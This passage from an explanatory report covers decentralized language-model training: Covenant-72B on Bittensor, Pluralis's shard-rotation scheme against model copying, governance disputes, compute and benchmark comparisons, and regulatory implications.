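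The evidence is weaker for contributors than for validators. Yuma consensus pays contributors according to validators' scores, regardless of the contributors' own stake. Contributors who earn a lot and keep their crypto tokens build up a large stake, so high earnings may be the cause of a large stake rather than its result. Trust is also a poor measure of quality, since validators can agree that a contributor's work is mediocre.

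These ranges combine subnets with tasks as different as translation and file storage, and the data end more than a year before Covenant-72B appeared. The study gives good reason to worry about who controls validation on Bittensor, but it does not show that Gauntlet rewarded stake instead of useful updates.

### Where the money comes from

Bittensor changed how it values subnets the day after the study's data end. Each subnet now has its own crypto token, called alpha, which people trade for TAO. The token's price affects how much newly created TAO the subnet receives. *The V431 Upgrade* (Arbos, 2026) explains that since July 2026 each subnet's share has depended only on alpha's average recent price, apart from a penalty for subnets that burn (destroy) contributors' payments. A contributor's income therefore depends on what investors will pay for alpha as well as on the quality of the work.

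A subnet can also stop paying contributors almost entirely. On 1 April 2026, after the Covenant-72B run had finished, Templar was burning 95% to 100% of contributors' payments, according to *Why is Templar (SN3) Currently Burning 95% to 100% of Miner Emissions?* in TAO Daily, a news site sympathetic to Bittensor.

Prime Intellect relied on contributors who donated their computing power or received credit for it, and INTELLECT-2 added penalties for rejected work. Psyche's software includes a payment program, the Treasurer, that lets the organiser of a run fund rewards. Contributors who complete a set period of training share the rewards equally, so the program does not have to rank their updates. Gensyn sold a crypto token in December 2025 and opened its main network in April 2026.

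### Open weights or shared ownership

Covenant AI, the company that developed Templar, released the weights (the trained parameters) of Covenant-72B, and Prime Intellect did the same for the INTELLECT models. Anyone can download, study and change them. Releasing the weights makes it hard to repay contributors from a model's earnings, because a business can run its own copy without paying the developer. Donations, investment or new crypto tokens have to pay for training instead.

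Under Pluralis's proposal, Protocol Learning, contributors would own shares in a model and receive part of the income from its use. This works only if nobody can take a complete copy of the model and offer it more cheaply. Pipeline parallelism gives each contributor only some of the layers, but an attacker could join one stage after another and copy them all.

Pluralis' *Unextractable Protocol Models* (2025) proposes a way to make pieces copied at different times incompatible. Suppose one contributor's piece, or shard, ends with a matrix $A$ and the next begins with a matrix $B$. Together they turn an input $x$ into $BAx$. At regular intervals, the system chooses a random invertible matrix $T$ and changes both shards:

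$$A' = TA, \qquad B' = BT^{-1}$$

The two changes cancel, so the model gives the same answers as before:

$$B'A' = BT^{-1}TA = BA$$

An attacker who copies the first shard while the system is using $T_1$, and the second after the system has switched to $T_2$, gets $BT_2^{-1}T_1A$ instead of $BA$. For example, suppose the shards were single numbers, 4 and 5, whose product is 20. The system could change them to 8 and 2.5, and later to 2 and 10, without changing the product. But an attacker who copied the 8 from the first pair and the 10 from the second would get 80.

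Pluralis tested the method on models with about 500 million and 1 billion parameters. At 32-bit precision, changing the shards 10,000 times altered perplexity, a measure of prediction error, by less than 0.01. Lower precision needs extra measures to control rounding errors. When the system changed the shards every 30 seconds, the running model took 3% longer to respond and used 10% more GPU memory and 0.1% more bandwidth. Training took 1.6% longer. An attacker could retrain mismatched shards until they worked together, but this took at least 60% as much text as training a new model.

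The protection fails if someone copies every shard between two changes, and the organiser may be in the best position to do this. Pluralis, for example, held a copy of every stage of Pluralis-8B, so pipeline parallelism would not have stopped it from obtaining the whole model.

Supporters of shared ownership argue that people will supply far more computing if they can earn from the result, which could fund models too expensive to give away. The objection is that without open weights, outsiders could not examine the parameters, adapt the model freely or run it in private, and they would lose access if the network closed. If donors or crypto investors would otherwise have paid for an open model of the same size, shared ownership deprives the public of these benefits. If nobody would have, it makes a new model available, though on restricted terms.

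### Covenant AI leaves Bittensor

The Covenant-72B weights were already public when Covenant AI left Bittensor on 9 April 2026, so users kept access to the model. The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* (2026) reports that Covenant AI's founder, Sam Dare, called Bittensor's promise that no single entity controls it "a lie". Dare said that Bittensor co-founder Jacob Steeves effectively controlled the three-person group that approves upgrades. He accused Steeves of suspending payments to Covenant's subnets, removing its power to moderate its own channels, deprecating its infrastructure, and timing large sales of crypto tokens to pressure the company.

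Steeves replied the next day, as reported in The Block's *Bittensor co-founder denies suspending subnet emissions after Covenant AI exit* (2026). He said he had no power to suspend payments. He said he had sold some of his alpha in Covenant's three subnets because they were not running and were burning nearly all their payments, and that his sales had affected their funding just as anyone else's would. He put the sales at less than 1% of what he had invested in Dare's teams. He admitted briefly stopping Dare from deleting posts in his channel, some of which he said were honest criticism, but said he later restored that ability. He did not answer the accusation that he controlled the upgrade group.

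Bittensor's own documentation supports part of Dare's complaint. According to *Governance*, three keys belonging to the Opentensor Foundation control upgrades and other privileged changes, and there is no voting on the blockchain. Contributors and investors therefore had no formal way to block a change. Steeves gave the foundation as his affiliation when he co-wrote the Gauntlet paper with Dare and others, but that does not establish that he directs all three keyholders.

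Bittensor has designed a replacement but had not introduced it by mid-2026. Under it, two of the three keyholders would approve a proposal, and up to 32 leading validators and subnet owners could then cancel the proposal with a 51% vote. If they did nothing, it would take effect.

The disagreement over payments is partly about what counts as control. A subnet's funding depends on its alpha price, so a large investor can reduce that funding by selling. Dare also had market power. He sold 37,000 TAO, worth about $10 million, as he left, according to TAO Daily's *Bittensor isn't going anywhere. Neither is Const*. TAO fell from $338 to $285 within two hours of his announcement.

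### Who owns a subnet after its developer leaves?

Dare also kept the key that identified him as Subnet 3's owner. At the time, nobody could transfer a subnet's ownership against the owner's will. Steeves complained in a community call that this let a departed owner keep collecting 18% of the subnet's new crypto tokens, according to TAO Daily's *Bittensor Community Presses Const on the Conviction Upgrade*. He proposed letting people win ownership by locking up alpha for a long time, which he called conviction.

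Bittensor put this into effect in July 2026 for subnets more than a year old, then tightened the rule in August. A challenger now needs more conviction than the owner, and it must also equal more than 18% of the subnet's eligible alpha, behind a single key (*Conviction Normalization*, Bittensor, 2026). The typical cost of a takeover rose from 1,765 TAO to 3,915. A challenger's locked alpha takes about 43 days to gain most of its weight, while an owner's counts immediately, so an attentive owner with enough alpha can always respond in time. When Bittensor announced the August rule, no challenger was ahead of the owner on any eligible subnet.

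### Subnet 3 becomes Teutonic

Dare said Covenant AI would continue working on decentralized training outside Bittensor and announce new projects. Steeves rebuilt Subnet 3 within days and renamed it Teutonic. TAO Daily's *Teutonic Is Live. Const Is Cooking* quotes him telling the community that he had written Templar's original mechanism, and that it was too limited because it forced everyone onto the same hardware. He also said that Covenant had needed the subnet's whole life to reach 72 billion parameters, and that Teutonic would train a trillion. According to the article, Steeves told people not to buy the subnet's alpha while Dare still held the owner key.

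Teutonic replaced cooperation within each round with a contest. Contributors download the current champion model, train it however they like, and submit the result as a challenger. Validators test both models on the same text. The challenger replaces the champion only if its average loss is lower by a set margin, 0.0015 by default, after a statistical allowance for chance. The champion's owner receives all payments to contributors until a challenger wins, whereas Gauntlet divides them among many people.

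The contest for Teutonic-I, marketed as a 10-billion-parameter model, ran from 2 June to 10 August 2026. Validators held 2,163 duels, and challengers won 203, according to dendriteholdings' *Teutonic-I 10B*. Contributors can try new data and methods, but about nine in ten challenges fail and add nothing to the model. SparseLoCo, by contrast, averages the work of up to 20 contributors in every round. A Teutonic contributor must also be able to train the whole model alone, which will be much harder at a trillion parameters.

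Whoever chooses the test text considerably influences what the contest produces, because contributors will train for whatever lowers the loss on that text. Teutonic used 12 datasets and adjusted the mixture during the run, but its model card does not list them. The model's weights are openly released.

*Teutonic-II 110B Genesis*, by greyAll, describes the starting model for the next stage. The model has 110 billion parameters, all still set to random values, and is about a ninth of the size Steeves promised.

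### Who can stop the other runs?

Alexander Long of Pluralis warned in *Protocol Learning, Decentralized Frontier Risk and the No-Off Problem* (2024) that if enough independent people train and run a model together, no single person or company may be able to shut it down. But he argues that open participation and shared governance would make such models safer overall than models controlled by a few companies.

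The companies behind these projects have kept some control over their larger runs. Prime Intellect could stop or redirect INTELLECT-2 on its own because it ran the central training cluster. Pluralis had similar power over Pluralis-8B because it ran some of the stages and issued credentials. Psyche uses a blockchain coordinator instead of a central server to direct each step, but Nous Research still decided who could contribute to Consilience.

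Templar spread control more widely, but its smaller run still depended on the leading validator and on commercial cloud storage. Gensyn's RL Swarm gives an organiser the least control over the models. If the swarm closed, participants could keep training their own models, but without other people's answers to learn from.

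## Model sizes, communication costs and benchmark results

Covenant-72B is the largest model that any of these projects has finished pretraining, and it took the most compute. The compute figures in the table follow a common rule of thumb for pretraining of six operations per parameter per token, about two to make the prediction and four to compute the gradient.

| Run | Date | Parameters | Tokens | Contributors | Operations |
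|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | Oct–Nov 2024 | 10B | 1T | 30 over the run, up to 14 servers at once | $6.0 \times 10^{22}$ |
| Templar-1B | 2025 | 1.2B | 100–200B (estimate) | 15 selected per round | about $10^{21}$ |
| Consilience 40B | 2025 | 40B | 1.2T of a planned 20T | approved contributors only | $2.9 \times 10^{23}$ |
| Node0-7.5B | Sept 2025 | 7.5B | 36.6B | open to consumer GPUs | $1.6 \times 10^{21}$ |
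| Covenant-72B | 2025–26 | 72B | 1.1T | at least 70 over the run, up to 20 per round | $4.8 \times 10^{23}$ |
| Pluralis-8B | May–June 2026 | 8.6B | 500B | 176 over the run, up to 60 machines at once | $2.6 \times 10^{22}$ |
| Pluralis-13B | Sept 2026 | 13B | 62.4B | home and rented GPUs | $4.9 \times 10^{21}$ |

Training Covenant-72B took eight times as much compute as training INTELLECT-1 and 1.7 times as much as training Consilience. Pluralis-13B, which Pluralis describes as a systems test, processed an eighth as much text as Pluralis-8B. Avraham and colleagues measured $3.1 \times 10^{22}$ operations for Pluralis-8B, somewhat more than the rule predicts. Teutonic-I has no comparable figure because most of its contributors' attempts failed.

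### Who took part

Lidin and colleagues counted at least 70 contributors to Covenant-72B, based on registrations on Bittensor. They treat 70 as a minimum because a registration can pass from one owner to another. But one owner can also hold several registrations, so the number of separate people and companies may be lower than 70.

In an average round, 24.4 contributors submitted updates and Gauntlet selected 16.9 of them, leaving about three in ten unused. Participation was lower than the developers had planned for, and the smaller group needed longer to get through the text. The developers had been gradually reducing the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, but because of the delay they held it constant for 13,500 steps in the middle of the run. The run's 6,190 rounds took about 21 minutes each, or three months in total.

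Training INTELLECT-1 took 42 days. It started on four servers and grew to 14, and training paused for 30 to 60 minutes whenever a new server downloaded the model. When four of 12 servers dropped out at once, Jaghouar and colleagues went back to a saved copy of the model.

The Pluralis-8B run had far more turnover. Over 40 days, its contributors' 330 machines joined 669 times and left 607 times. When many left together around step 40,000, the loss rose briefly but recovered within a few thousand steps without intervention. Demand exceeded the 60 places, with requests to join from 612 IP addresses. Of these, 208 got in, after a median wait of 5.8 hours.

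Pluralis still supplied much of the computing power itself. Its public dashboard showed its share at 92% early in the run. When the run was at its fastest, the first and last stages, which Pluralis ran alone, had 30% of the total computing power. If its machines in the middle stages were the same type as its others, Pluralis was still providing a little over half of the total.

### Time spent exchanging updates

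Lidin and colleagues report that Covenant-72B's contributors computed for 20 minutes in each round and then exchanged updates for 70 seconds on average, so they spent 94.5% of their time computing. According to the same paper, INTELLECT-1's contributors computed for 38 minutes and exchanged updates for 8.3 minutes, spending 82.1% of their time computing. Per training step, exchanging updates took 2.3 seconds for Covenant-72B and 5 seconds for INTELLECT-1, even though Covenant-72B is seven times as large.

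Distance accounts for some of the difference. When all of INTELLECT-1's servers were in the United States, Jaghouar and colleagues measured a median exchange time of 103 seconds, so the servers spent 95.7% of their time computing. Adding servers in Europe raised the exchange time to 382 seconds, and adding servers in Asia raised it to 469 seconds.

Covenant-72B's 70-second communication time is too short for the connection speeds that Lidin and colleagues report, which were at most 110 megabits per second for uploads and 500 for downloads. Each update is about 2 gigabytes, which takes 143 seconds to upload at 110 megabits per second. At 500 megabits per second, downloading the other contributors' updates takes more than eight minutes in an average round, with 16 updates, and ten minutes in a full round, with 19. At those speeds, contributors would have spent only 60% to 65% of their time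 computing.

The paper does not explain the discrepancy. It also cites an earlier SparseLoCo run, with an 8-billion-parameter model and 15 contributors, in which the exchange took 12 seconds. With the same compression and speed limits, the upload alone would have taken 16 seconds and the downloads 49. The limits may have been in megabytes per second, not megabits, which would make them eight times higher. Covenant-72B's exchange would then take 80 to 95 seconds, much closer to the reported 70. If that reported figure is right, contributors in a full round must have downloaded at more than 4 gigabits per second, which is plausible for rented data-centre servers but not for most homes.

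A GPU can also be busy while running far below its rated speed. INTELLECT-1's GPUs ran at 36% of their rated speed when spread across three continents, compared with 43% when they did not communicate. Covenant-72B's batch sizes imply about 23% for a contributor with eight B200s. Pluralis-8B achieved 24%.

Avraham and colleagues compared Pluralis-8B with a data-centre run of a similar model on H100 GPUs. For the same rated computing power, Pluralis-8B processed 63% as many tokens. Machines in the middle stages typically spent 276 milliseconds computing on each passage of text and another 139 waiting for data. Bandwidth above the required 200 megabits per second made no difference, but machines with the longest delays processed about 40% fewer passages than those with the shortest. Some of that gap comes from hardware, because the machines with short delays more often had data-centre L40S cards.

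### What the benchmarks can show

Lidin and colleagues tested Covenant-72B against two other decentralized models and several trained in data centres. MMLU has four-choice exam questions in 57 subjects, so guessing scores about 25%. ARC-Challenge contains school science questions. In HellaSwag, the model picks the most plausible continuation of a passage, and in WinoGrande it identifies what an ambiguous word refers to.

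| Model | Trained | MMLU | ARC-Challenge | HellaSwag | WinoGrande |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covenant-72B | over the internet | 67.1 | 56.8 | 80.6 | 75.9 |
| INTELLECT-1 (10B) | over the internet | 32.7 | 44.8 | 70.3 | 63.3 |
| Consilience 40B | over the internet | 24.2 | 31.1 | 63.7 | 57.0 |
| LLaMA-2-70B | in a data centre | 65.6 | 57.4 | 84.3 | 80.4 |
| K2 (65B) | in a data centre | 65.5 | 53.8 | 82.9 | 76.4 |
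| LLaMA-2-7B | in a data centre | 41.7 | 45.1 | 76.2 | 69.4 |

Covenant-72B roughly matches LLaMA-2-70B on MMLU with 57% as much compute, but trails it on HellaSwag and WinoGrande. It scores far higher than the other decentralized models. INTELLECT-1 does better when the prompt includes five worked examples. Jaghouar and colleagues tested it that way and reported an MMLU score of 37.5, between the original LLaMA-7B (35.1) and LLaMA-13B (46.9), which Meta trained on as much text as INTELLECT-1.

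Templar's developers ran the comparison. It cannot isolate the effect of open participation because Covenant-72B has seven times as many parameters as INTELLECT-1 and was trained on different text. Nous Research stopped Consilience after 6% of its planned training, so the model's MMLU score, which is about the level of random guessing, is weak evidence about Psyche's method or the effect of approving contributors in advance.

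Covenant-72B was trained on higher-quality material for the final 14.2 billion tokens, just over 1% of its training text. About a quarter of this material was instruction data. The switch raised the model's MMLU score from 62.5 to 67.1. Before it, Covenant-72B was behind both LLaMA-2-70B and K2.

Those models were also old by the time Covenant-72B appeared; Meta had released LLaMA-2 in 2023. Jack Clark wrote in issue 449 of his newsletter, *ImportAI*, that Covenant-72B would have pleased users in 2023 or 2024 but was a little old-fashioned in 2026. Clark co-founded Anthropic, which trains its models in data centres.

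A better test would train the same model on the same text twice, once with open participation and once without. Lidin and colleagues came closest to this by comparing Templar-1B with a conventional run on the same dataset. Both models scored 51.0 on HellaSwag. Templar-1B scored 71.4 on PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, against 71.9 for the conventional model, and 59.2 against 58.9 on easy science questions. At that size, open participation did not noticeably harm the model, although Templar-1B may have processed more text.

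For Pluralis-8B, Avraham and colleagues report training loss instead of benchmark scores. They compare it with a model of the same design trained on the same text in a data centre. This is a cleaner comparison than the one for Covenant-72B, but the data-centre run covered only 27,000 of the 60,000 steps. Over those steps, the data-centre model's loss was slightly lower than Pluralis-8B's. Pluralis-8B's final loss was 2.41, which is not comparable with the losses of models trained on other text. Its training stopped 39% of the way through the planned reduction in learning rate, so it might have improved with a proper final stage.

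Smaller experiments suggest how much unreliability the Pluralis method can tolerate. With a 1-billion-parameter model, training stayed on course when some machines did ten times as much work as others. Learning slowed sharply when fewer than about 85% of the expected machines completed each round of averaging, but recovered after the faulty machines were gone.

### The chat version of Covenant-72B

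Covenant AI also trained a chat version on 14.8 billion tokens of conversations and worked problems. It did this separately from the open run, so the chat version's results partly reflect ordinary centralized training.

| Test | What it measures | Covenant-72B-Chat | K2-Chat | LLaMA-2-70B-Chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | following precise instructions | 64.7 | 45.5 | 40.7 |
| MATH | competition mathematics | 26.3 | 19.1 | 10.7 |
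| MMLU | knowledge across subjects | 67.4 | 67.9 | 63.1 |
| GSM8K | school arithmetic problems | 63.9 | 79.0 | 52.2 |
| BBH | varied reasoning problems | 55.0 | 69.8 | 63.2 |
| MuSR | reasoning about long stories | 39.7 | 46.6 | 48.7 |

Covenant-72B-Chat is clearly best at following instructions and at competition mathematics, but worst on both general reasoning tests. Lidin and colleagues chose conversation data that covered mathematics, code and instructions, and this choice may explain these results better than the original model's training does.

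### Reinforcement learning results

Prime Intellect made INTELLECT-2 by taking QwQ-32B, a finished reasoning model from Alibaba, and training it further on mathematics and coding problems. More than 800 machines generated rollouts, according to *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) by the research group Epoch AI.

INTELLECT-2's gains over QwQ-32B were small. In Prime Intellect's tests, the score on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, rose from 76.6 to 78.8, and the score on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, rose from 66.1 to 67.8. The 2025 AIME score rose only from 64.8 to 64.9, and the score for following instructions fell from 83.4 to 81.5. Alibaba had already trained QwQ-32B heavily with reinforcement learning, which left less room for improvement. The results show that the distributed training system worked, but not that it can produce a much better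 model.

Gensyn tested the idea behind RL Swarm in a 2025 experiment with SAPO (Swarm sAmpling Policy Optimization). It trained eight copies of a half-billion-parameter model on short reasoning puzzles that a program could score. In each round, every copy was trained on eight sets of rollouts, and Gensyn varied how many of those came from the copy itself and how many from the others.

| Own sets | Sets from others | Total reward compared with learning alone |
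|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0 | — |
| 6 | 2 | +52% |
| 4 | 4 | +94% |
| 2 | 6 | +68% |

An even mix of a copy's own rollouts and others' worked best. Copies that relied mostly on others' rollouts improved less steadily and sometimes lost skills they had just gained. These percentages compare total rewards over the whole experiment, so the final models were not necessarily 94% more accurate. In a larger public trial, sharing helped a weak model but made little difference to a newer, stronger one of similar size, so the benefit may shrink as the participating models improve.

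### Distance from the frontier

In December 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the largest decentralized pretraining runs had used about 1,000 times less computing than the largest models of the time, such as xAI's Grok 4. Covenant-72B, which was still in training then, did not narrow the gap, because its final total falls within the range Epoch AI gave for the earlier runs. According to Clark, Covenant-72B used about 160 GPUs at a time, while frontier models use tens or hundreds of thousands.

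Epoch AI found that the computing used in decentralized runs had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with five-fold for frontier models. If both trends continued, decentralized training would catch up in about five and a half years, around mid-2031. The runs since then have grown more slowly than that. Consilience used about five times as much computing as INTELLECT-1, and Covenant-72B used 1.7 times as much as Consilience. The two Pluralis runs of 2026 were smaller than either. If frontier training kept growing five-fold a year, the gap between frontier and decentralized runs at the end of 2026 would be closer to 5,000-fold.

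Epoch AI also estimated that Templar's network ran at $9 \times 10^{17}$ operations per second, about 300 times slower than the largest data centres. That speed looks too high. The batch sizes and round times that Lidin and colleagues later published imply about $8 \times 10^{16}$ operations per second, even with all 20 places filled. At that speed, the network would be nearly 4,000 times slower than the largest data centres.

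Epoch AI does not expect slow connections to be the main limit, because developers have yet to combine many of the known ways to reduce traffic. But with DiLoCo, one such method, going from one group of machines to eight wastes about a third of the computing, and Epoch AI roughly projects that training across 10,000 groups would need six times as much computing as in a data centre. Finding enough hardware is the harder problem. At its peak, Folding@home, the largest volunteer computing project so far, could have supplied about $2 \times 10^{25}$ operations in 100 days, enough for a model like GPT-4. A network with as much equipment as Bitcoin's, worth about $30 billion, could train a model at the 2025 frontier. Epoch AI concludes that networks could grow 30 to 3,000 times larger but probably will not catch up this decade.

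Decentralized training matters for regulation because many proposals rely on monitoring large data centres, and governments can find a few huge sites much more easily than thousands of small ones. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than $10^{25}$ operations, about 20 times Covenant-72B's total. A network as powerful as Folding@home could exceed that threshold without any single large site. For now, though, a contributor to a run like Covenant-72B needs a server with eight advanced GPUs, so regulators could still track the sale and rental of such hardware.

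### What Prime Intellect and Nous Research did next

Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-3, the successor to INTELLECT-2, in a centralized setting. Epoch AI thinks the model's success could still help lead to larger decentralized reinforcement-learning runs. By late 2026 the company was also selling other developers the tools and computing power to train and run models. *Rewriting Prime Agent in Rust* (Thomas, Müller and Karten, 2026) describes the company's coding agent, which users had downloaded more than 300,000 times since August. More than 2,000 copies of the agent worked together for two weeks to rewrite the agent's software, using Prime Intellect's hosted models and isolated test environments. The company plans to use the same infrastructure for automated research and reinforcement learning.

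Nous Research kept Psyche but stopped concentrating on a single large pretraining run. *The Next Phase of Psyche* announced several smaller runs in parallel, including experiments to find the best mixture of training text. The company also used the network to post-train Hermes 4.3, teaching a finished 36-billion-parameter model from ByteDance to follow instructions and reason. It trained a second version centrally for comparison. Nous Research's *Introducing Hermes 4.3* reports that the Psyche version scored higher on a set of tests, and the company released both versions so that others could check.

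That comparison is more direct than Covenant-72B's, but it covers post-training by a company that chose its own contributors. Nous Research has since released an autonomous assistant, Hermes Agent, and continued to adapt other companies' models. Its *Introducing Arete-27B* (2026) describes a version of Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B that Nous trained to reinforce what it calls Western values.
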